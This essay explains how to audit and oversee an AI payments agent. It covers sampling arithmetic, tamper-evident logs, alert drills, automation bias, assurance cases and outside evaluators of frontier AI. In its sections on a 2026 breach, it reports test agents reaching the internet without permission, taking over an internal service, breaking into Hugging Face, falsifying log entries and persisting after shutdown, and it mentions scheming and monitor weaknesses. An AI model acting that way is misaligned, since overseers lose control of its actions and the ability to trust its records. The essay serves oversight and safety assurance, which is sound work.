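The head of accounts must approve every payment above 10,000 euros, and must compare the invoice with the delivery note first. Suppose there were 600 such payments in the quarter, and the auditor wants to know how often she approved one without a delivery note. He picks 59 at random and finds no lapse. If the true lapse rate were 5 per cent, the chance of such a clean sample would be

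0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

That is just under 5 per cent, so he can say with 95 per cent confidence that the lapse rate is below 5 per cent. With 58 records the chance would be 5.1 per cent, so he needs at least 59.

If he is prepared to accept one lapse, he needs a larger sample. He has to add the chance of no lapses to the chance of exactly one, and the total first falls below 5 per cent at 93 records:

0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.0085 + 0.0415 = 0.0500

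If there are two lapses, he needs 124 records. Auditors usually look these figures up. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit of 4.9 per cent for 60 records with no lapses. With one lapse, the limit is 5.2 per cent for 90 records and 4.7 per cent for 100. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide for auditors of American housing programmes, is a little stricter and sets the minimum at 65 records with no lapses.

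As with the test invoices, the auditor should fix the sample size in advance. Even a good safeguard may fail the test, because someone who skips one check in 100 has a 45 per cent chance of at least one lapse in a sample of 59.

A lapse rate below 5 per cent may still involve a lot of money. Five per cent of 600 payments is 30, and if they average 25,000 euros, 750,000 euros could have been paid without a proper check. The PCAOB accepts that a safeguard can be effective without working every time, which is reasonable when other safeguards back it up. By the same arithmetic, the auditor would need 299 clean records to show a lapse rate below 1 per cent. He might as well have a program check all 600 payments for a delivery note.

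The list he samples from matters as much as the sample size. If he picks from a folder of approvals, he will never come across a payment that nobody approved, so he should take his 59 payments from the bank's list of transfers above 10,000 euros. HUD OIG tells auditors to check that the list is complete and to define what counts as an exception before they start. He should also find out why any lapse happened. If the head of accounts was ill and had no deputy, one lapse in the sample may point to a fortnight of unchecked payments.

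Even if every approval in the sample has a delivery note attached, the auditor can't tell from this whether the approver read it. To test her decision, he has to compare the note with its invoice himself, and this shows whether she was right but not how carefully she checked.

### Limits and logs

Testing the bank's limit takes much less sampling, because a conventional program applies the same rule every time. The auditor can try to send 10,001 euros from the agent's own account without an approval, and a small sum to an account that isn't on the list. If the bank rejects both, he still needs evidence that the rule didn't change during the quarter, such as the bank's record of every change to the settings and who made it. The PCAOB treats an automated safeguard as lower risk only if the safeguards over the computer systems also work.

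He should test what the agent can actually reach as well as what its manual lists. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, but they reached it through an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI now recommends that organisations keep trying to break their own limits, because a series of small changes can create an unintended gap.

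A log is better evidence if the agent can't write to it. The bank or a separate program should make the entries. Engineers can make later tampering visible by chaining the entries, which means the program calculates a short code from each entry and the code of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An auditor who receives the latest code every evening will notice if somebody has rewritten earlier entries.

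The chain can't reveal a payment that never entered the log. To check for missing payments, the auditor has to pick transfers from the bank statement and look for each one in the log. A secure log also may not contain the right information, as Solozobov's artificial cases showed. Morgan (2026) proposes linking each decision to the versions of the model, data, settings and policies in force when the system made it. Without the version number, an auditor could not tell whether the double payments began with an update. Morgan hasn't tried the proposal on a working system.

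### Alerts, shutdowns and reversals

The third subclaim was that someone notices any departure within an hour. If the finance director is satisfied with her staff noticing 95 departures in 100, she can test this by having a colleague plant some, such as payments to an unlisted account that the company owns. The colleague should include nights and weekends. The arithmetic is the same as for the approvals, so her staff would have to notice 59 out of 59 within the hour, which means planting about one for each working day of the quarter. If the colleague plants only 20 and the staff notice them all in time, the director can be 95 per cent confident only that they notice more than 86 per cent.

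False alarms make it harder for staff to keep responding promptly. Suppose the monitoring program flags 20 payments a day, while the agent makes one wrong payment every ten days. Even if the program catches every wrong payment, only one alert in 200 is real, and the staff will soon expect each alert to be false.

She can test the fourth subclaim with drills. An unannounced drill at three in the morning shows whether the employee on duty recognises a reason to stop the agent, has the password, and knows whom to wake. The bank's records show whether any payment left after the stop. Reversal needs a separate drill. The agent sends 125 payments an hour, so the two-hour queue holds about 250. If staff take an hour to notice a problem and ten minutes to stop the agent, they have 50 minutes before the first wrong payment leaves, or 12 seconds for each payment in the queue. That isn't enough time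 to examine them all, so staff should practise cancelling the whole queue and checking the payments later.

Drills are a poor measure of reliability. Three successful monthly drills show with 95 per cent confidence only that the procedure works more than 37 per cent of the time. Drills are useful for uncovering faults, such as an expired password.

### Whether human overseers catch errors

Many of these safeguards ultimately rely on a person to spot mistakes, and decades of experiments give reasons to doubt that they will. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those who had a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those who had none. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice when it was wrong, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Psychologists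 call this automation bias.

Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

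Rare errors are even harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images for an object missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. If an agent pays one invoice in 10,000 wrongly, the errors its overseer has to find are 100 times rarer than that.

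People can still help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A clerk who knows the suppliers may well be better than the agent at spotting a strange bill.

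None of these experiments tested a clerk who checks an agent's payments, so the finance director has to measure her own clerk's catch rate. Suppose the agent makes two wrong payments per 10,000 and the clerk reviews payments in the queue. The clerk has to catch half of the wrong payments to bring the rate down to 1 in 10,000. If the finance director plants five wrong payments and the clerk catches all five, she can be 95 per cent confident that the clerk's catch rate exceeds one half. If the clerk misses one, she needs a test in which the clerk catches seven out of eight. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The test may overstate the clerk's usual catch rate, though, because planting errors makes them more common.

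Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes faulty systems seem legitimate and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person assigned to check them. Green wants an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. The experiments support his demand for evidence. They cast less doubt on oversight by a person who can freeze an account when a simple rule is broken, since that job doesn't require judging each case better than the system does.

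Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

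These requirements are sensible and resemble the auditor's test of design. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and an overseer who knows about automation bias may still defer to the system. The bank that refused Alice's loan could provide a stop button, a trained overseer and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether that overseer ever corrects a wrong refusal.

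### Alerts and logs in the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had monitoring in place when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the monitoring raised alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, about a month before the first alert, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

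| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test run. On-call staff decide that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | A third alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach and stops the tests. |

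The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An auditor who checked only whether the 27 June alert went off and whether somebody investigated it would have recorded a success. The failure was in what people decided afterwards. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were when they dealt with the second alert. The finance director could leave less to judgement by deciding beforehand which events stop the agent and who may restart it, but this would cause some unnecessary stops.

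OpenAI also had an automatic reviewer in its commercial products that might have worked as a safeguard, but it was not part of the test environment. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. Shutting the models down also took time, since staff could stop only the copies they knew about. By 23 July they had reported that everything running on the family of models involved was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version and shut it down.

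Logs helped to reconstruct what the agents did, but OpenAI had almost too much material to read. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, largely from the agents' own logs on a system they had used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them.

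The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could but had to trust much of it unchecked, and they found errors they had missed for some time. A Mother Jones article on the outside assessments that OpenAI later announced quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

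To test how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the records covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They also estimated that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases they found were small and obvious. The dates and the number of messages are therefore fairly reliable. The account of the agents' motives deserves more caution, because it often relies on passages that an AI system selected and summarised.

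The investigators think a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. A company can partly avoid this dilemma by deciding in advance what questions it will need to ask about its agent's records. If the payments agent's log has separate fields for the order, the delivery note, the approver and the software version, an ordinary program can find every payment that lacks a delivery note in seconds. A person or another model will have to read through pages of the agent's reasoning if the same facts are scattered there instead.

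### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had a much simpler record and still failed to use it properly. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this, and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning.

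Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform officials in meetings. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million, and in a settlement with prosecutors it admitted filing a false report.

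An auditor who tested Cruise's cameras would have found that they operated effectively. The weakness was that the people entitled to know what the cameras had recorded relied on employees with an interest in how the crash looked. The payments agent's log has the same weakness if the finance director decides which parts of it her visitor sees. She could have the bank send its record of every payment straight to internal audit. She could also require any incident report to list what happened from the first wrong payment to the last, including what the agent did after somebody noticed.

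## Putting the evidence into an assurance case

By July the finance director has trial results, bank records, reports on planted alerts and notes from three drills. If she gives her visitor only this evidence, he has to work out for himself why a drill at three in the morning is relevant to whether the agent is under control. She writes that reasoning down in an assurance case so that he can follow it and object to it.

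### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim is the statement one person wants another to accept, and the evidence is a record of facts, such as a test log. People tend to leave out the argument, which Lee and colleagues describe as a rule that connects what somebody knows or assumes to the claim.

Marta Weiss found that 2,000 invoices matched their orders. Concluding that the company owed the money requires a rule such as "if an invoice matches its order, the company owes the amount". Nobody wrote that rule down. If they had, anyone in accounts could have objected that a second invoice for the same order would match too. A better rule would also require a delivery note and no earlier payment for that delivery. It still has a gap, because the company may have returned the goods, but the gap is smaller and everyone can see it.

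Engineers often draw a large case as a diagram. One widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came from the University of York in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller goals support a larger one. Circles hold references to evidence, and ovals hold assumptions. A small diamond under a rectangle marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

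The top goal for the payments agent is "The agent's payments are under control", with the version, operating domain and quarter noted beside it. The strategy is to argue for each part of the definition of control separately, which gives the four subclaims. Each subclaim depends on at least one assumption and has at least one defeater, a reason to doubt it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
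|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Something outside the agent enforces its limits | The bank rejected test transfers above 10,000 euros and to unlisted accounts | The agent can pay only from this bank account | The agent could pay a 15,000-euro bill as two payments of 7,500 |
| 2. Fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 is unauthorised | A clean trial of 30,000 invoices, each checked against its order, delivery note and past payments | The delivery notes are right | The agent may have taken more care in the trial than it does with real money |
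| 3. Someone notices at least 95 departures in 100 within an hour | Staff noticed 59 planted departures out of 59 in time | Somebody covers every shift, including holidays | None of the 59 was a double payment |
| 4. A named person can stop the agent and reverse its payments | Unannounced drills, and the bank's record of what left afterwards | The bank accepts cancellations at any hour | Payments marked "urgent" may skip the two-hour queue |

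The finance director has to answer each defeater. For the split bill, she needs to change the checking program so that it adds up everything the agent has paid against one order and holds any payment that takes the total above 10,000 euros. The bank may be able to switch off urgent payments for the agent's account. She can retest the third subclaim with planted double payments. The doubt about the trial is harder to remove, but by July she can have the program recheck the quarter's 60,000 real payments and base the subclaim on those. If she can't answer a defeater, she has to narrow the claim or tell the visitor that the doubt remains.

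Defeaters can also apply to the strategy. Suppose staff notice a wrong payment after an hour and take another 70 minutes to stop the agent and cancel the queue. Subclaims 3 and 4 are both true as she worded them, but the payment has already gone out.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose she ends up 95 per cent sure of each subclaim. The top goal needs all four to be true. If her doubts about them are independent, the probability of that is

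0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

She may not know whether the doubts are independent, but she can still find the worst case. The chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the doubts about n subclaims are d₁, d₂ and so on, then

P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Four doubts of 5 per cent add up to 20 per cent, so she can be at least 80 per cent sure that all four subclaims are true. Her confidence could be as high as 95 per cent if the same circumstances would make all four false. If she is also only 95 per cent sure that the subclaims are enough to establish the top goal, her minimum confidence in that goal is 75 per cent.

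To be 95 per cent sure of all four subclaims without assuming independence, she has to keep the total doubt to 5 per cent, for example 1.25 per cent each. When reviewers were 90 per cent confident in the design, she needed about 8,300 clean invoices to become 95 per cent sure of the second subclaim. By the same method, she needs about 24,100 to become 98.75 per cent sure. She can save some testing by dividing the doubt unequally. If she can get her doubt about the bank's limit down to 0.25 per cent, she can allow 2.25 per cent on the second subclaim, which takes about 17,500 clean invoices.

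The figures she adds up must be probabilities that the subclaims are true. To turn the "95 per cent confidence" from a clean sample into such a probability, she has to combine it with an opinion formed before the test, such as the reviewers' judgement of the design.

The calculations are much less useful for a large case. With 100 claims that are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all are true is 37 per cent if the doubts are independent. Without that assumption, it could be as low as zero. A reader would learn more from finding out which of the 100 doubts could make the case fail.

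### The search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby have built a stricter kind of assurance case, Assurance 2.0, around this search. They borrow a test from philosophy, under which a belief is justified only if no further information would overturn it. Nobody can prove that a claim about a payments agent passes this test, so the people who write and review a case have to look hard for reasons to doubt it, until they can't think of any more that matter.

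Assurance 2.0 limits an author to a few kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a result, bringing in evidence, or substituting a claim about one thing for a claim about another. Each step needs its own justification. When the finance director uses the trial to argue about real payments, she makes a substitution, and she has to explain why the agent behaves the same way in both. Reviewers then know where to look for the defeater about the trial. Once raised, a defeater stays in the case with its answer, which reviewers can also challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to settle whether the argument is logically sound before assigning it probabilities, and to judge separately whether the remaining doubts are tolerable.

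To judge when to stop searching, she could have two reviewers work separately. If one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's defeaters. If his 10 are also about half of all the defeaters, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones. She could also plant a few mistakes in a copy of the case and count how many the reviewers notice.

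### The BIG argument

Assurance 2.0 is about how to reason from one claim to another. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what a case leaves out when different specialists argue separately about the model, the product and the ethics. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper calls for safety cases that weigh safety against values such as privacy, connect the technical argument to the social one, and build on established safety engineering.

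The template, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), starts with an ethical argument, which has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. The second level is an argument about the whole system, which must cover what happens both inside and outside the operating domain. The lowest level contains arguments about the models, with one form for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

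The ethical argument includes the claim that no group bears a system's risks without getting any of its benefits. The finance director's four subclaims don't address this. All four could still be true if the agent paid large suppliers promptly but kept holding back small suppliers' valid invoices.

Habli and colleagues also show how to turn a hazard into a testable requirement. In one of their examples, a satellite uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system has to identify 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures, place each within 200 metres of its true position, and inform the services within three hours of the fire starting. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so the system must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

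Authors attach separate arguments about confidence to particular points in the diagram. For example, an author who claims to have dealt with every hazard has to explain how the team looked for hazards and who reviewed the list. In the payments case, somebody should have asked at this point who had looked for double payments.

### Which evidence to bring

Lee and colleagues' January 2026 framework sorts evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, which can overlap. Her trial is empirical evidence, and the agent's payment log is operational data. The reviewers' opinion of the design is expert-driven evidence, and anything the supplier learned from the model's activations is mechanistic. Formal methods provide mathematical proofs, which she might get for the small program that blocks second payments but not for the language model. Comparative evidence would set the agent beside the clerks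 who used to do the job, and model-based evidence might come from a simulation. The visitor can use the list to notice when a case rests entirely on one kind of evidence.

Comparative evidence needs particular care. Lee and colleagues point out that people often judge an AI system against existing staff or software that nobody formally certified. If a company's clerks paid one invoice in 1,000 wrongly, an agent that did equally well would make ten times as many wrong payments as the second subclaim allows. If nobody measured the clerks' error rate, there is no basis for claiming that the agent is no worse than they are.

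### Where regulators expect a case

According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, railways after the King's Cross and Clapham accidents, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. Regulators moved from writing detailed rules and checking compliance to setting goals and having operators show how they met them, because operators know their own plant and detailed rules can lag behind technology. Under a British nuclear site licence, the operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and identify the limits and conditions that safety requires.

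UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider but doesn't specify a number of test miles. Under the UN regulation on automated driving, which government experts drew up for adoption in 2026, manufacturers are also expected to support their claims with a safety case, alongside an audit of how they manage safety.

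The EU AI Act doesn't require the provider to set out an argument connecting the contents of its technical file to a claim. No general rule requires an assurance case for an agent that pays invoices, so the finance director would write hers because her visitor wants to be convinced.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, but acknowledged that there was "little clarity on what frontier AI safety cases would look like", in a passage that Feakins and colleagues quote. Earlier that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues had sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer might argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges the model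 safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic published three sketches of such arguments the same year. It said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally support a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Its newer Risk Reports and the Alignment Risk Update on Claude Mythos Preview are the nearest thing to a worked case for a real model. The update has a top claim, rival explanations that the argument must exclude, and some defeaters Anthropic raised itself.

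However, the top claim was that the risk was "very low", without giving a threshold. Outsiders can't tell what result would have refuted that claim without figures for how much doubt there was beforehand and how likely the auditors were to detect a problem. This falls well short of the ideal Anthropic itself set out in 2024. An invented figure would be worse than none, but Anthropic could have given a range and explained what would change it.

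OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

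The guidelines ask for evidence about how training shapes the model's behaviour and how well the company contains and monitors the model. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new discovery undermines the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

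The dissent report is in effect a search for defeaters, and the automatic pause covers one way an alert can go unanswered. But the pause wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when staff did respond to the alert and decided to let the test continue. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That doubt is reasonable, because a team can complete every item without showing that the items are enough.

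The guidelines also apply only to the reinforcement learning stage, not to deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

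### Whether frontier developers have borrowed the right thing

Feakins and colleagues argue that most frontier safety cases share little with the industrial practice they are named after. Their main complaint is that frontier developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then test it and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. In aviation, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests are one part of that argument.

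They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The same mistake let the double payments through. Another proposal is to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although a safety case is meant to fit the argument to the system.

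The critique is most convincing about decisions that developers control, such as what data to use, how to contain a model during training and who may stop a run. OpenAI's guidelines partly address it for these decisions. The critique is less convincing about the model itself, because developers have no detailed specification of its behaviour and so must rely heavily on tests.

Feakins and colleagues' own proposals have the same problem. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, in which extra training reduced the rate of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rate in real use could be higher, and the developer wouldn't know how much risk it had accepted.

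They also recommend a British principle under which an operator must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This works for a spill at a chemical plant, but it doesn't tell a developer when it has done enough to prevent the end of humanity. They describe the severity of that outcome as seemingly infinite, so hardly any cost of preventing it would be grossly disproportionate.

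Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more basic objection to a policy under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and must halt development if they reject the argument. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also thinks a check on deployment comes too late, since thieves could steal a dangerous discovery from a company that never releases the model.

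In principle, if nobody can make a compelling case, the reviewers should refuse. Westover predicts that they won't. Whether he is right depends on who the reviewers are and what happens to them if they refuse, which are determined by how the review is set up rather than by the case itself.

### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that building an assurance case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The finance director's file illustrates the danger, because its first version included only tests for things the agent did well.

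In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. The people involved had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

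Defenders of safety cases reply that this was bad practice. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" to change what their authors looked for, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Habli and colleagues say that a safety case is a way of thinking about safety, and that without this attitude it can become a bureaucratic exercise.

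That is probably true, but it makes the method hard to fault, since people can blame any failure on the wrong attitude. Assurance 2.0 and OpenAI's dissent reports are a better reply to Leveson because they give somebody the job of proving the author wrong. They work only if that person is free to do so, which is one reason to have outsiders check a case. Authors also have to update a case when the system changes, or they will be defending an old version.

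A further objection is that nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues accept that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence, and that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, argues for following industrial methods more closely, and its case would be much stronger if somebody had measured what those methods achieve.

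Good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to get. Industries usually adopted them after a disaster, when they were changing much else as well. Major accidents are also rare. If an industry had one every ten years on average, it would have to go 30 years without another before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Prescriptive rules are just as hard to test, so the lack of evidence is no reason to prefer them.

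Researchers could answer a narrower question much sooner, which is whether an assurance case helps reviewers find faults. They could take the records of an agent that sometimes makes the same payment twice, give them to one group of reviewers as a plain file and to another as an assurance case, and count how many in each group find the fault. If the second group did no better, the effort of writing the case would be hard to justify. A third group should get a case whose list of defeaters omits the double payments, to test whether a long list of answered doubts persuades reviewers to stop looking.

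## Having outsiders check the evidence

The finance director chose the claims, gathered the evidence and wrote the assurance case, and she would be embarrassed if the agent turned out to be paying suppliers twice. Her visitor may believe she is honest and still want someone else to check the evidence.

An outside auditor can be worth having even if the company's own staff are better at finding faults. Suppose internal audit would find 80 per cent of serious faults in the agent, but the company would admit only half of those. The visitor would then learn of 40 per cent of serious faults. If he starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a serious fault, a clean report from the company lowers that chance to 6.3 per cent. A clean report from an outside auditor who finds only 60 per cent of serious faults, but reports every one he finds, would instead lower it to 4.3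 per cent.

Much of the evidence that frontier model developers hold is also too sensitive to publish. A LessWrong post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, argues that even if a developer competently checked a training run for scheming, it could not give anyone else a reason to believe the result. An outsider who has seen the private evidence can at least vouch for the conclusion.

Outsiders also find new information. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a report in May 2026 on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In a pilot review in July and August, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its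 internal agents. OpenAI reported that it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### What a useful check needs

Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They also need time. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days.

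For the payments agent, expertise means knowing how suppliers cheat. An independent auditor loses nothing by delivering bad news, which rules out the consultancy that installed the agent. Access should include bank statements sent directly by the bank and conversations with clerks without their manager in the room. The right to publish means the visitor gets the auditor's report rather than the finance director's summary.

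An auditor can expose a fault only if they have access to the part of the system where it lies, recognise it and are free to report it, so a weakness in one condition limits what the others can achieve. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 50, 80 and 90 per cent, a fault has a 36 per cent chance of reaching the reader, and a clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. If the auditor recognised every fault they had access to, a clean report would lower the estimate only to 5.8 per cent. Giving the original auditor 90 per cent access would lower it to 3.8 per cent.

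Expertise and independence are hard to find together, because many of the people who understand frontier developers have worked for one. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. METR lives on donations and says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs those companies to let it in. It is also short of people. Its chief executive has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

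### The arrangements of autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model does, but they reveal much less about how the company trained the model or what the model does for the company's own staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outsiders would work inside their companies.

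Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR researchers access similar to what its employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, based on Infobae, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

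| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the previous year | Earlier research with OpenAI on models that behave differently when they know they are in a test |
| Independence | Takes no payment, but Anthropic chose it | OpenAI chose it, and also selects the staff it may talk to |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods |
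| Time | By November, one investigation had taken a few months | Four months |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes for them |

METR has the better terms, mainly because Anthropic's employees can talk to it much as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. METR is also allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

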